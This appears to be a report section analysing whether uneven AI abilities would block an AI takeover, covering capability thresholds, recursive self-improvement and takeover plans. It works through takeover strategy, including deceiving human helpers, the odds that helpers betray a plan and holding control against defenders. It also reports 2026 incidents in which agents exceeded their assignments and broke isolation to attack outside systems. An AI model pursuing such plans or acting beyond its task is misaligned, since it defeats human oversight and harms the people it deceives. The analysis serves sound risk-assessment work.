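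A broader argument is that the first human-level AI will be a "buggy mess", because all complicated software has faults, as do people. Developers fix the faults that interfere with a product's main job but have little reason to look for others. A system built to run a factory might misjudge a general or a crowd, and nobody would have corrected the error in advance. The argument is most convincing for skills that a system can't practise. Developers can generate millions of programming exercises, but they don't have records of thousands of secret takeovers to train a system on.

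The related "bullseye" argument compares AI development to aiming at two small targets. One is AI systems that have no wish to take over the world, and the other is systems that could do it. People stay safe if developers hit the first target before the second. Supporters think the second is very hard to hit, since none of the eight billion people with general intelligence could conquer the world alone. Systems that wanted power but lacked the ability would try and fail, and each failure would prompt tighter monitoring and more safety research, making the next attempt harder.

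Critics reply that companies are already training models in planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and managing organisations, because customers will pay for these skills. An AI attempting a takeover would need much the same skills, so they are not as neglected as the buggy-mess argument suggests. Critics add that an AI aware of its weak skills could avoid plans that relied on them, or wait until a later version had improved them. Waiting would be risky, however, because a rival system with different goals might act first or help people defend themselves.

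The bullseye argument also relies on people responding to warnings faster than AI improves. If a failed attempt only led to a better-trained successor, it would make people less safe. Neither argument includes a number for how good a system would have to be. Both are reasons to think an early takeover is less likely, but they don't show that gaps in ability would protect people for long.

### Intelligence without knowledge or access

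Great intelligence might seem able to make up for anything else. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that it can't. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, scores a system from 0 to 1 on intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which means the actions its permissions, tools and physical access allow. The system's effect on the world is then:

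(I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for following known procedures, and the third for using access directly, with or without understanding. Under this rule, knowledge and control can make up for low intelligence, but high intelligence achieves very little without them. A system with I = 1 but only 0.1 for knowledge and control has a total of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12, while one with I = 0.1 and 0.9 for both of the others has a total of 1.79.

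Luuk derived the formula from general principles, not measurements, so the invented totals show only the direction of the effect. That direction still matters for safety, because a developer who feels safer because a model has poor judgement could remove much of that protection by giving the model wide access and a detailed manual.

Luuk also simulates research by agents of different intelligence. At each step, an agent picks the best available idea with probability b, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is:

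b + (1 − b) × r

When one idea in ten is useful, an agent with b = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time, and an agent with b = 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The better agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful ideas are. Slow experiments slow down even an agent that always chooses well, which took 902 units of time in a simulated physical field and 9.4 in a digital one. When some steps in the digital field needed outside approval, the better agent's measured advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

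The ceiling follows from Luuk's use of "intelligence" to mean only skill at choosing the next idea to test. A real scientist might also invent a faster test or replace an experiment with a calculation. The simulation still gives good reason to think that permissions and slow physical work can limit a very able system, though Luuk accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital work. Hacking is mostly digital, so they may limit a model that is strong at hacking less than one that is strong in biology.

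Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access together as though every disaster required the same combination. People can do great harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy. A limited system may also be hard to control once organisations use it widely or let it influence important decisions. A gap in a system's abilities could therefore block one path to catastrophe without affecting another.

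### Borrowing the missing ability

An AI system can use tools to make up for a weak ability, much as a person with a bad memory can keep a diary. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a test for whether a tool extends an ability or just hides its absence. The benefit should last from one session to the next, carry over to new situations, and survive when the tool is partly broken. A person can still do sums slowly without a calculator, but a model's performance may collapse if a database it depends on fails.

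That test suits the question of takeover well, because defenders would try to break the AI's tools. Better memory software helped GPT-6 Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games, but nobody was trying to delete its notes. Even without interference, tools don't always help. Huang and colleagues gave their models an agent program with files for recording possible next steps, places already visited, dead ends and likely answers. Of the eight models that could operate it properly, seven were no more accurate overall than when they just reasoned before answering.

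The same experiments suggest that some gaps in ability are smaller than the models' answers make them look. Huang and colleagues trained a simple program to judge from a model's internal values whether a proposed answer was valid. The program was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. The models seem to have held useful information that did not reach their answers. Better training might help them use it, although part of the program's accuracy came from its own training on examples.

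People are a more flexible substitute than tools. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay about AI's economic effects, describes work in which output is the product of success at every task. If a manager can cheaply give each task to whoever does it better, the output becomes:

max(h₁, m₁) × max(h₂, m₂) × … × max(hₙ, mₙ)

Here h is the human's score on a task and m is the model's. In the invented example with five abilities, a person who scores 0.9 on the model's weakest task would raise the product from 0.23 to 0.69. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case in AI research, where a model that was excellent at engineering could speed up the work while people willingly kept supplying the ideas.

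So a system's dependence on people protects the public only if those people would refuse to help, but they might not know what they were contributing to. An AI system could hire a technician for an ordinary-looking job, or deceive an employee about who was giving the orders. The results on persuasion make this plausible but don't prove it. The helper also needs the missing skill, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests.

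Any secret helper might expose the plan. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and their help raises the chance of completing a weak step from 30% to 90%. Recruiting them is worthwhile only if the chance that they all stay quiet is above one third. That is true for up to 21 helpers. With 22, the chance falls to 32%, and the system would do better to attempt the step itself. This limit does not apply to work done openly in a company.

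*On Jaggedness* also notes that some jobs are too interconnected to split into separate tasks, so a manager has to give the model a mixture of work it does well and work it does badly. But it predicts that people will design new ways of working in which AI is good at every step. An AI system that wanted power could likewise choose a plan made up of steps it does well. In the invented example, a plan that needed only the four strongest abilities would succeed 76% of the time. People could rely on a weak ability for protection only if they were confident that every workable plan required it.

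### Many copies and repeated attempts

A system with a 23% chance of success could try again, or run many copies of itself at once. *On Jaggedness* points out that a model's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as in the search for a proof that is easy to check. When a single failure could be disastrous, the model's worst performance matters most.

If one success were enough and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

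1 − (1 − 0.23)¹⁰ ≈ 93%

Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of a model have the same network and so the same gaps. In METR's tests of GPT-5, for example, all the model's attempts at a task of about two hours usually ended the same way. The weakest score of 0.3 might mean that the system has the ability in only 30% of possible situations, rather than that each attempt has a 30% chance of success in any situation. If so, no number of attempts would help in the other 70%.

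Failures can also alert defenders. They might repair the weakness the system had used, look for other copies or shut it down.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 93% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign | 37% |
| The weakest ability always works in 30% of situations and never works in the others | 30% |

These invented cases show that what happens between attempts matters a lot. Copies that acted at the same time would give defenders less time to learn from the first failure. They could also try different plans, which would make their chances of success less alike. A system with a real gap in its abilities gains far more from trying a new plan than from repeating the old one a thousand times.

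Defenders' failures can be correlated too. Sienicki and Sienicki mention that institutions may come to rely on the same AI models and computer systems, so one fault could affect many of them together. That would help an attacker with a single strong ability, because a method that worked once might work almost everywhere.

### The agent incidents of 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files.

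The attack shows that a system with uneven abilities can do harm outside a test. The agents needed to hack and to share what they found, and they could do both. They didn't need a plan for governing a country or running a business. The attack also makes the idea of many cooperating copies less speculative. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack had ended.

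But the agents did not keep control of anything that people couldn't take back. OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, so it provides little evidence about how a serious attempt to gain lasting power would go.

AISI's simulated tests give a second example. The Next Web reported that in these tests, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, attacked software outside its assignment without being told to. It completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs like these were independent, four would give about a 75% chance of at least one success.

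In AISI's tests, however, a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program, also rejected malicious code. Skill at writing code was not enough, because the attack depended on the maintainer's judgement. A maintainer who has caught one bad submission will probably look harder at the next, so the figure of 75% is too high for repeated attempts on the same project.

Breaking in also differs from keeping control because an intruder needs to succeed only once, so many attempts can make up for a low success rate. A system that has taken control has to keep it every day against people who now know about the system. If it had a 99% chance of keeping control each day, independently of the other days, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and a less than 3% chance of lasting a year. To do better, it would have to weaken its opponents over time. Neither the attack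 on Hugging Face nor AISI's simulations tested whether a model could do that.

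## Would the missing abilities arrive one at a time?

So far, the dangerous abilities that AI companies watch for have arrived at different times. OpenAI's models reached the company's first threshold for hacking about seven months after its first threshold for biology, and Anthropic says its models still fall short of its higher threshold for biological weapons. These intervals give people time to react, but they may not last. A plan that needs several abilities can become workable as soon as the last one arrives, and an AI system that was very good at AI research might help produce the other abilities.

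### The developers' own thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for making new ones (CB-2). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

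| Date | Developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats a system as High in biology |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Names GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical in hacking |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Finds that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, the upper hacking tier or, with some uncertainty, the AI research threshold |
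| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Declares the AI research threshold met, because of what it expects from future models |

The apparent order in the table, with biology first, hacking second and AI research third, partly reflects where the companies set their thresholds. If a company sets a low threshold for biology and a high one for AI research, its models will usually pass the biology threshold first, even if they are better at AI research.

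Comparing models from different companies is harder still. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at its top level for hacking. Two months later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's own upper tier, which requires a model to run complete operations alone, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. These two decisions alone don't show whether Mythos is a weaker hacker than Astra or Anthropic's bar is higher.

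The dates are also those of companies' decisions, which can come before or after a model gains the ability. OpenAI made its February decision as a precaution. It says it had preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, more than three weeks before it announced its decision on that model. The definitions of the thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons.

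A company's decisions about a single model are better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and kept several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model. These weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce human experts.

Mythos 5.2 did better. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A single threshold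 for biology therefore hides how jagged the model's abilities are.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The scores keep rising a little, and each time Anthropic judges that they are still too low. Unless the company sets a cutoff score in advance, outsiders can't tell how close a model is to the threshold.

All of these decisions concern weapons, hacking or AI research, so they can't show where persuasion, long-range strategy or the ability to command people would fall in the order.

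### Gradual progress and sudden danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers who want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable, which can copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research. Sable combines these abilities to take over. The philosopher William MacAskill and others object that such abilities would be unlikely to appear suddenly, because language models have so far improved gradually.

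One reply is that gradual improvement in an underlying skill can produce a fast change in who wins. Chess ratings are a good example. If a player's rating is D points above an opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

A computer rated 382 points below a grandmaster can expect to score 10% in games between them, and one rated 382 points above can expect to score 90%. Chess engines have gained roughly 50 rating points a year for decades. Another 50 points hardly changed the results when engines were much weaker or much stronger than grandmasters, but in between, the same steady gains took them from almost certain to lose to almost certain to win.

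But at 50 points a year, the change from 10% to 90% takes about 15 years, which gives the grandmaster plenty of warning. At 400 points a year, it takes less than two. Gradual progress therefore leads to a sudden reversal only if the skill rises quickly compared with the range over which the contest is close. Nobody knows how wide that range would be in a struggle between an AI system and human institutions, which have many more ways to respond than a chess player.

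The success rate of a plan that needs several abilities can change faster than any of those abilities. Suppose a plan needs four, and a system succeeds at three of them 50% of the time and at the fourth 5% of the time. If the successes are independent, the plan works in 0.6% of attempts. Raising the first three abilities to 95% increases this to only 4%. If the fourth then also rises to 95%, the plan works 81% of the time. Someone watching only for successful plans would have seen almost nothing until the last ability improved, even though separate tests would have shown the other three rising much earlier.

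A long wait for the last ability would give people more time to study the others, but those would keep improving in the meantime. If persuasion took three years longer than hacking to reach a dangerous level, the first system with both would be a much better hacker than the first one that could hack at a dangerous level. People would gain from the delay only if they used it to strengthen their defences at least as fast as the abilities improved.

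Some people who expect sudden danger also argue that the required abilities will probably arrive close together, since all of them depend on general intelligence and none has to far exceed that of the best humans. The evidence is mixed. Test scores do rise together, but models passed elite debaters at written persuasion while their skill at avoiding detection in a network barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Abilities that all depend on general intelligence can therefore still reach human level years apart.

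MacAskill accepts that the change could be very fast, taking months to years. The disagreement is therefore more about whether weaker systems would give clear warnings, and whether people would act on them, than about whether progress is smooth. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without gaining lasting control of anything, and OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. But a failed attack is a useful warning only if the next system is not already strong enough to succeed.

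### Is there a critical threshold?

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a small increase in the same underlying ability could change how the whole system behaves. They compare this to nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces on average k new ones. If k is 0.99, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 370 after 100 generations and to practically none after 1,000. If a little more uranium raises k to 1.01, they grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000.

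Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the human brain. It has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times as large, and our ancestors' brains grew in small steps. Yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that at least one threshold probably lies between chimpanzee brains and ours, though they don't know what it was. It may have been language, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. The mixture would resemble the four-ability plan.

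These comparisons show that smooth growth can have abrupt effects, but not that AI has such a threshold ahead. Physicists can calculate k, but nobody has an equivalent number for intelligence. Human history is also a doubtful guide, because people needed thousands of years to build up the knowledge that took them to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge part of this problem. AI models have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so whatever made the difference for humans may not matter for AI.

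One suggestion is that long-term memory and continuous learning could be the missing piece. Better memory software sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, but that isn't evidence that better memory would fix all the model's other weaknesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to surpass humans and to destroy humanity if people keep improving it, whether that takes a short or a long time. Their argument doesn't depend on sudden thresholds, but thresholds matter to them because people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left to act.

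### Developers work on the weakest point

The last missing ability may also arrive sooner than its past progress suggests, because it attracts the most work. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single technical or social problem that stalls a whole system. Hughes studied the growth of electrical networks and noticed that the system moved forward quickly once engineers solved such a problem.

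Mollick's example is slide presentations. Language models could already summarise a book and plan a talk, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, text included. The models had understood books well enough for more than a year, but that skill became useful for making presentations when image generation improved.

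A small missing ability can keep a large job from being fully automated. In one study that Mollick describes, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, a job he says would normally take about 12 years of human work. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases, which accounted for less than 1% of the errors. Someone judging by an average score would have thought the work was almost fully automated long before the model could be left to do it alone.

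Developers have commercial reasons to fix some of the weaknesses that would hold back an AI system attempting a takeover. Customers want models that remember more, correct their own errors and complete long projects. Fewer customers would pay for a model that can hide a plan for months, so skill at concealment may improve more slowly, or only as a by-product of other training.

Better models won't remove every obstacle, either. Mollick points out that an AI system might find promising drugs ten times as fast, but a clinical trial still has to recruit patients and wait for results. He also expects each sudden advance to expose more work that AI does badly, which has been true so far in his own field, office work. This pattern protects people from a takeover only if the newly exposed weaknesses matter for seizing power.

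### An older dispute about sudden abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities really appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and nobody could have predicted in large models by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the tests. Morris and colleagues mention both sides without deciding between them.

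The way a test is scored could create a jump. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's chance of scoring is p⁵.

| Accuracy per digit | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

Progress looks steady when measured by the number of correct digits, but counting only perfect answers shows almost nothing and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong point about forecasting, because a measure that gives partial credit can reveal an ability while it is still developing. Their point is less reassuring about danger. A forged login that is 80% correct doesn't grant access, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice.

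A November 2026 result from Anthropic bears on this dispute. The company tracks its models with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and had earlier reported a one-time jump in capability when it developed its Mythos models. With the results for Mythos 5.2, it found that a lasting increase in the pace of progress fits the trend better than a single jump, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz.

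Abilities can seem to arrive in a single jump partly because a company kept the intermediate models to itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but not once the chart includes unreleased ones. The public would still experience such a jump as sudden.

An index that combines many benchmarks can also rise smoothly while one ability inside it jumps, so the finding doesn't rule out surprises. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company also warned investors that new capabilities may come to light only after a model is in use.

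### If skill at AI research comes first

The order in which the other abilities arrived would matter much less if AI became very good at AI research early. A system that could improve training methods could be set to work on its own weaknesses or its successor's. The full version of this process, in which AI designs better AI with little or no human help, is called recursive self-improvement.

Companies have strong reasons to use AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making this the company's central business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. OpenAI is more cautious. It wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, but writes that nobody yet knows how to carry the process all the way safely, and that it should not necessarily seek rapid self-improvement.

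#### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of this work Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

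Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI and people collaborate, and none of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this striking six-month increase, and the ratings don't measure how much Claude speeds up the company by leading tasks. If the index measured shares of working time, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, all the work together would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because human code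 reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed of research from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's effective output. Some colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions. The condition that each line is as useful as before is also hard to meet, because code that takes almost no effort to write may be longer or less valuable.

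OpenAI's evidence is the work its researchers give to agents. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

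The word "intern" fits because, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next goal, due by March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

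#### Whether progress is faster

A company can automate a lot of work without improving its models any faster, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

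Six weeks later, METR, an outside group, came closer to finding one, after an 11-week investigation in which Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the AECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

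That estimate contradicts Anthropic's September statement less than it seems to. AI alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast if it caused just over half of the increase, and 1.9 times as fast if it caused all of it. Both figures are below 2, though the confidence interval extends well above 2.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.88, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but called this conclusion uncertain. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more, so the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. The policy applies to a doubling that the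 company either observes or expects.

In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the early-warning threshold. If so, the formal decision came about four months late.

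The public can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details would show other companies how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

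#### Whether the process feeds itself

Doubling the pace of progress once is different from a pace that keeps increasing. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, and the improvements from that faster research add a further speed-up r times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is:

10% ÷ (1 − r)

The first 10% eventually becomes 20% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because each round adds at least as much as the last and the pace keeps rising until something else limits it. A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold, and this is the best candidate for a real threshold in AI.

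We can't infer r from METR's 1.9, since a strong initial push with weak feedback could produce the same figure as a weaker push with strong feedback. Reports from Anthropic staff are weak evidence that the effect was growing. Those who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR's research on similar surveys had shown that people are bad at estimating this. The gap between 12 times the personal productivity and 1.9 times the progress also suggests that employees exaggerate, that other parts of the work slow them down, or both.

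Computing power is an obvious limit, because even a researcher with many good ideas needs chips to test them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and possibly compute, to become the main constraints. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop capabilities from advancing faster, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. McCandlish says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could still increase further.

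#### Whether it would fill the other gaps

Even an AI that was very good at AI research would close some gaps more easily than others. It could write practice problems, build simulated workplaces and design better memory systems, all of which are forms of software engineering. Morris and colleagues single out skill at learning how to learn as a strength that might lead to rapid progress in other areas. They also acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might remove all its relative weaknesses this way, though they expect jaggedness to last.

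Weaknesses that come from missing experience would take longer to fix. A system can't deduce how a particular ministry reacts to a crisis, or how a pump fails after ten years in salt water. It would have to gather data, run experiments or find people who know, and all of these take time outside the computer. An AI researcher might still reduce that time by learning more from each example.

OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also help defenders by working on AI safety and protecting important systems. How much it helps will depend on what people assign it to do. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for work that AI was carrying out. The company notes that safety research often needs less compute than training, so these shares somewhat understate the effort.

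AI research ability therefore makes dangerous abilities less likely to keep arriving at well-spaced intervals. At 1.9 times the old pace, a seven-month interval would shrink to less than four months, even if the abilities arrived in the same order and no feedback loop started.

### What tests of one ability can warn of

Developers who test abilities separately learn which safeguard each one needs, and they can learn this before anyone has combined that ability with others. After the preliminary evidence of 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in environments with higher security. In November, according to PYMNTS, it offered only approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI could take both steps without deciding whether Astra could take over the world.

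A warning about one model may not slow the company that receives it. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI infers that researchers partly switched to models the new rules didn't cover. If those models were catching up in the same ability, the restrictions delayed that ability less than the 59.2% fall would lead one to expect.

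Testing abilities separately can also rank systems wrongly. A developer might set a threshold of 0.95 for each of five abilities. If system A scores 0.9 on all five, and system B scores 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other four, the developer would apply stronger safeguards only to B. But if the scores are independent chances of success, A would succeed at a plan that needs all five abilities 59% of the time, and B only 6%. B might well be more dangerous if someone misused its one strong ability, so the thresholds suit that risk better than the risk of a takeover.

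A developer could respond by testing abilities together. For example, Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 measured how well a model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, which takes planning, writing and persuasion. A version with less safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Such exercises are closer to a real plan, but a low score doesn't show which ability was missing or how soon it might arrive, so combined tests are most useful alongside separate ones.

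Timing is a problem for both kinds. Anthropic admits in its prospectus, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that it has sometimes noticed a significant acceleration in its development only afterward. Outsiders see even less. METR's investigation covered a model that finished training in September or October and was stronger than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. A test that a company runs just before release can come after months of internal use, when an AI system has the best access to the people and computers that build its successor.

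Morris and colleagues propose tracking a model's floor, meaning its level in its weakest ability, as well as its peaks. They observe that current safety frameworks mostly cover peaks, such as skill at hacking or biology. They think a higher floor makes new dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised skills need a base of general ones. In their view, it may also show that a model is becoming able to carry out complicated plans. They don't recommend tracking the floor alone, because a jagged model could then have a peak that nobody expected.

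The proposal addresses the mistake in the example of systems A and B, where the floor would have been 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. But the floor depends on which abilities are on the list. A floor meant to warn of takeover should cover only the abilities that some workable plan requires, and researchers disagree about which ones those are.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that a large change in the jaggedness index could be an early sign of danger. The index alone would be hard to interpret because it rises when a strong ability improves sharply and falls when the weakest abilities improve, and either change could be dangerous. A published profile would show which had happened. It would need to score the same model on every listed ability, and companies would need to repeat it for each new model, including unreleased models they use internally.
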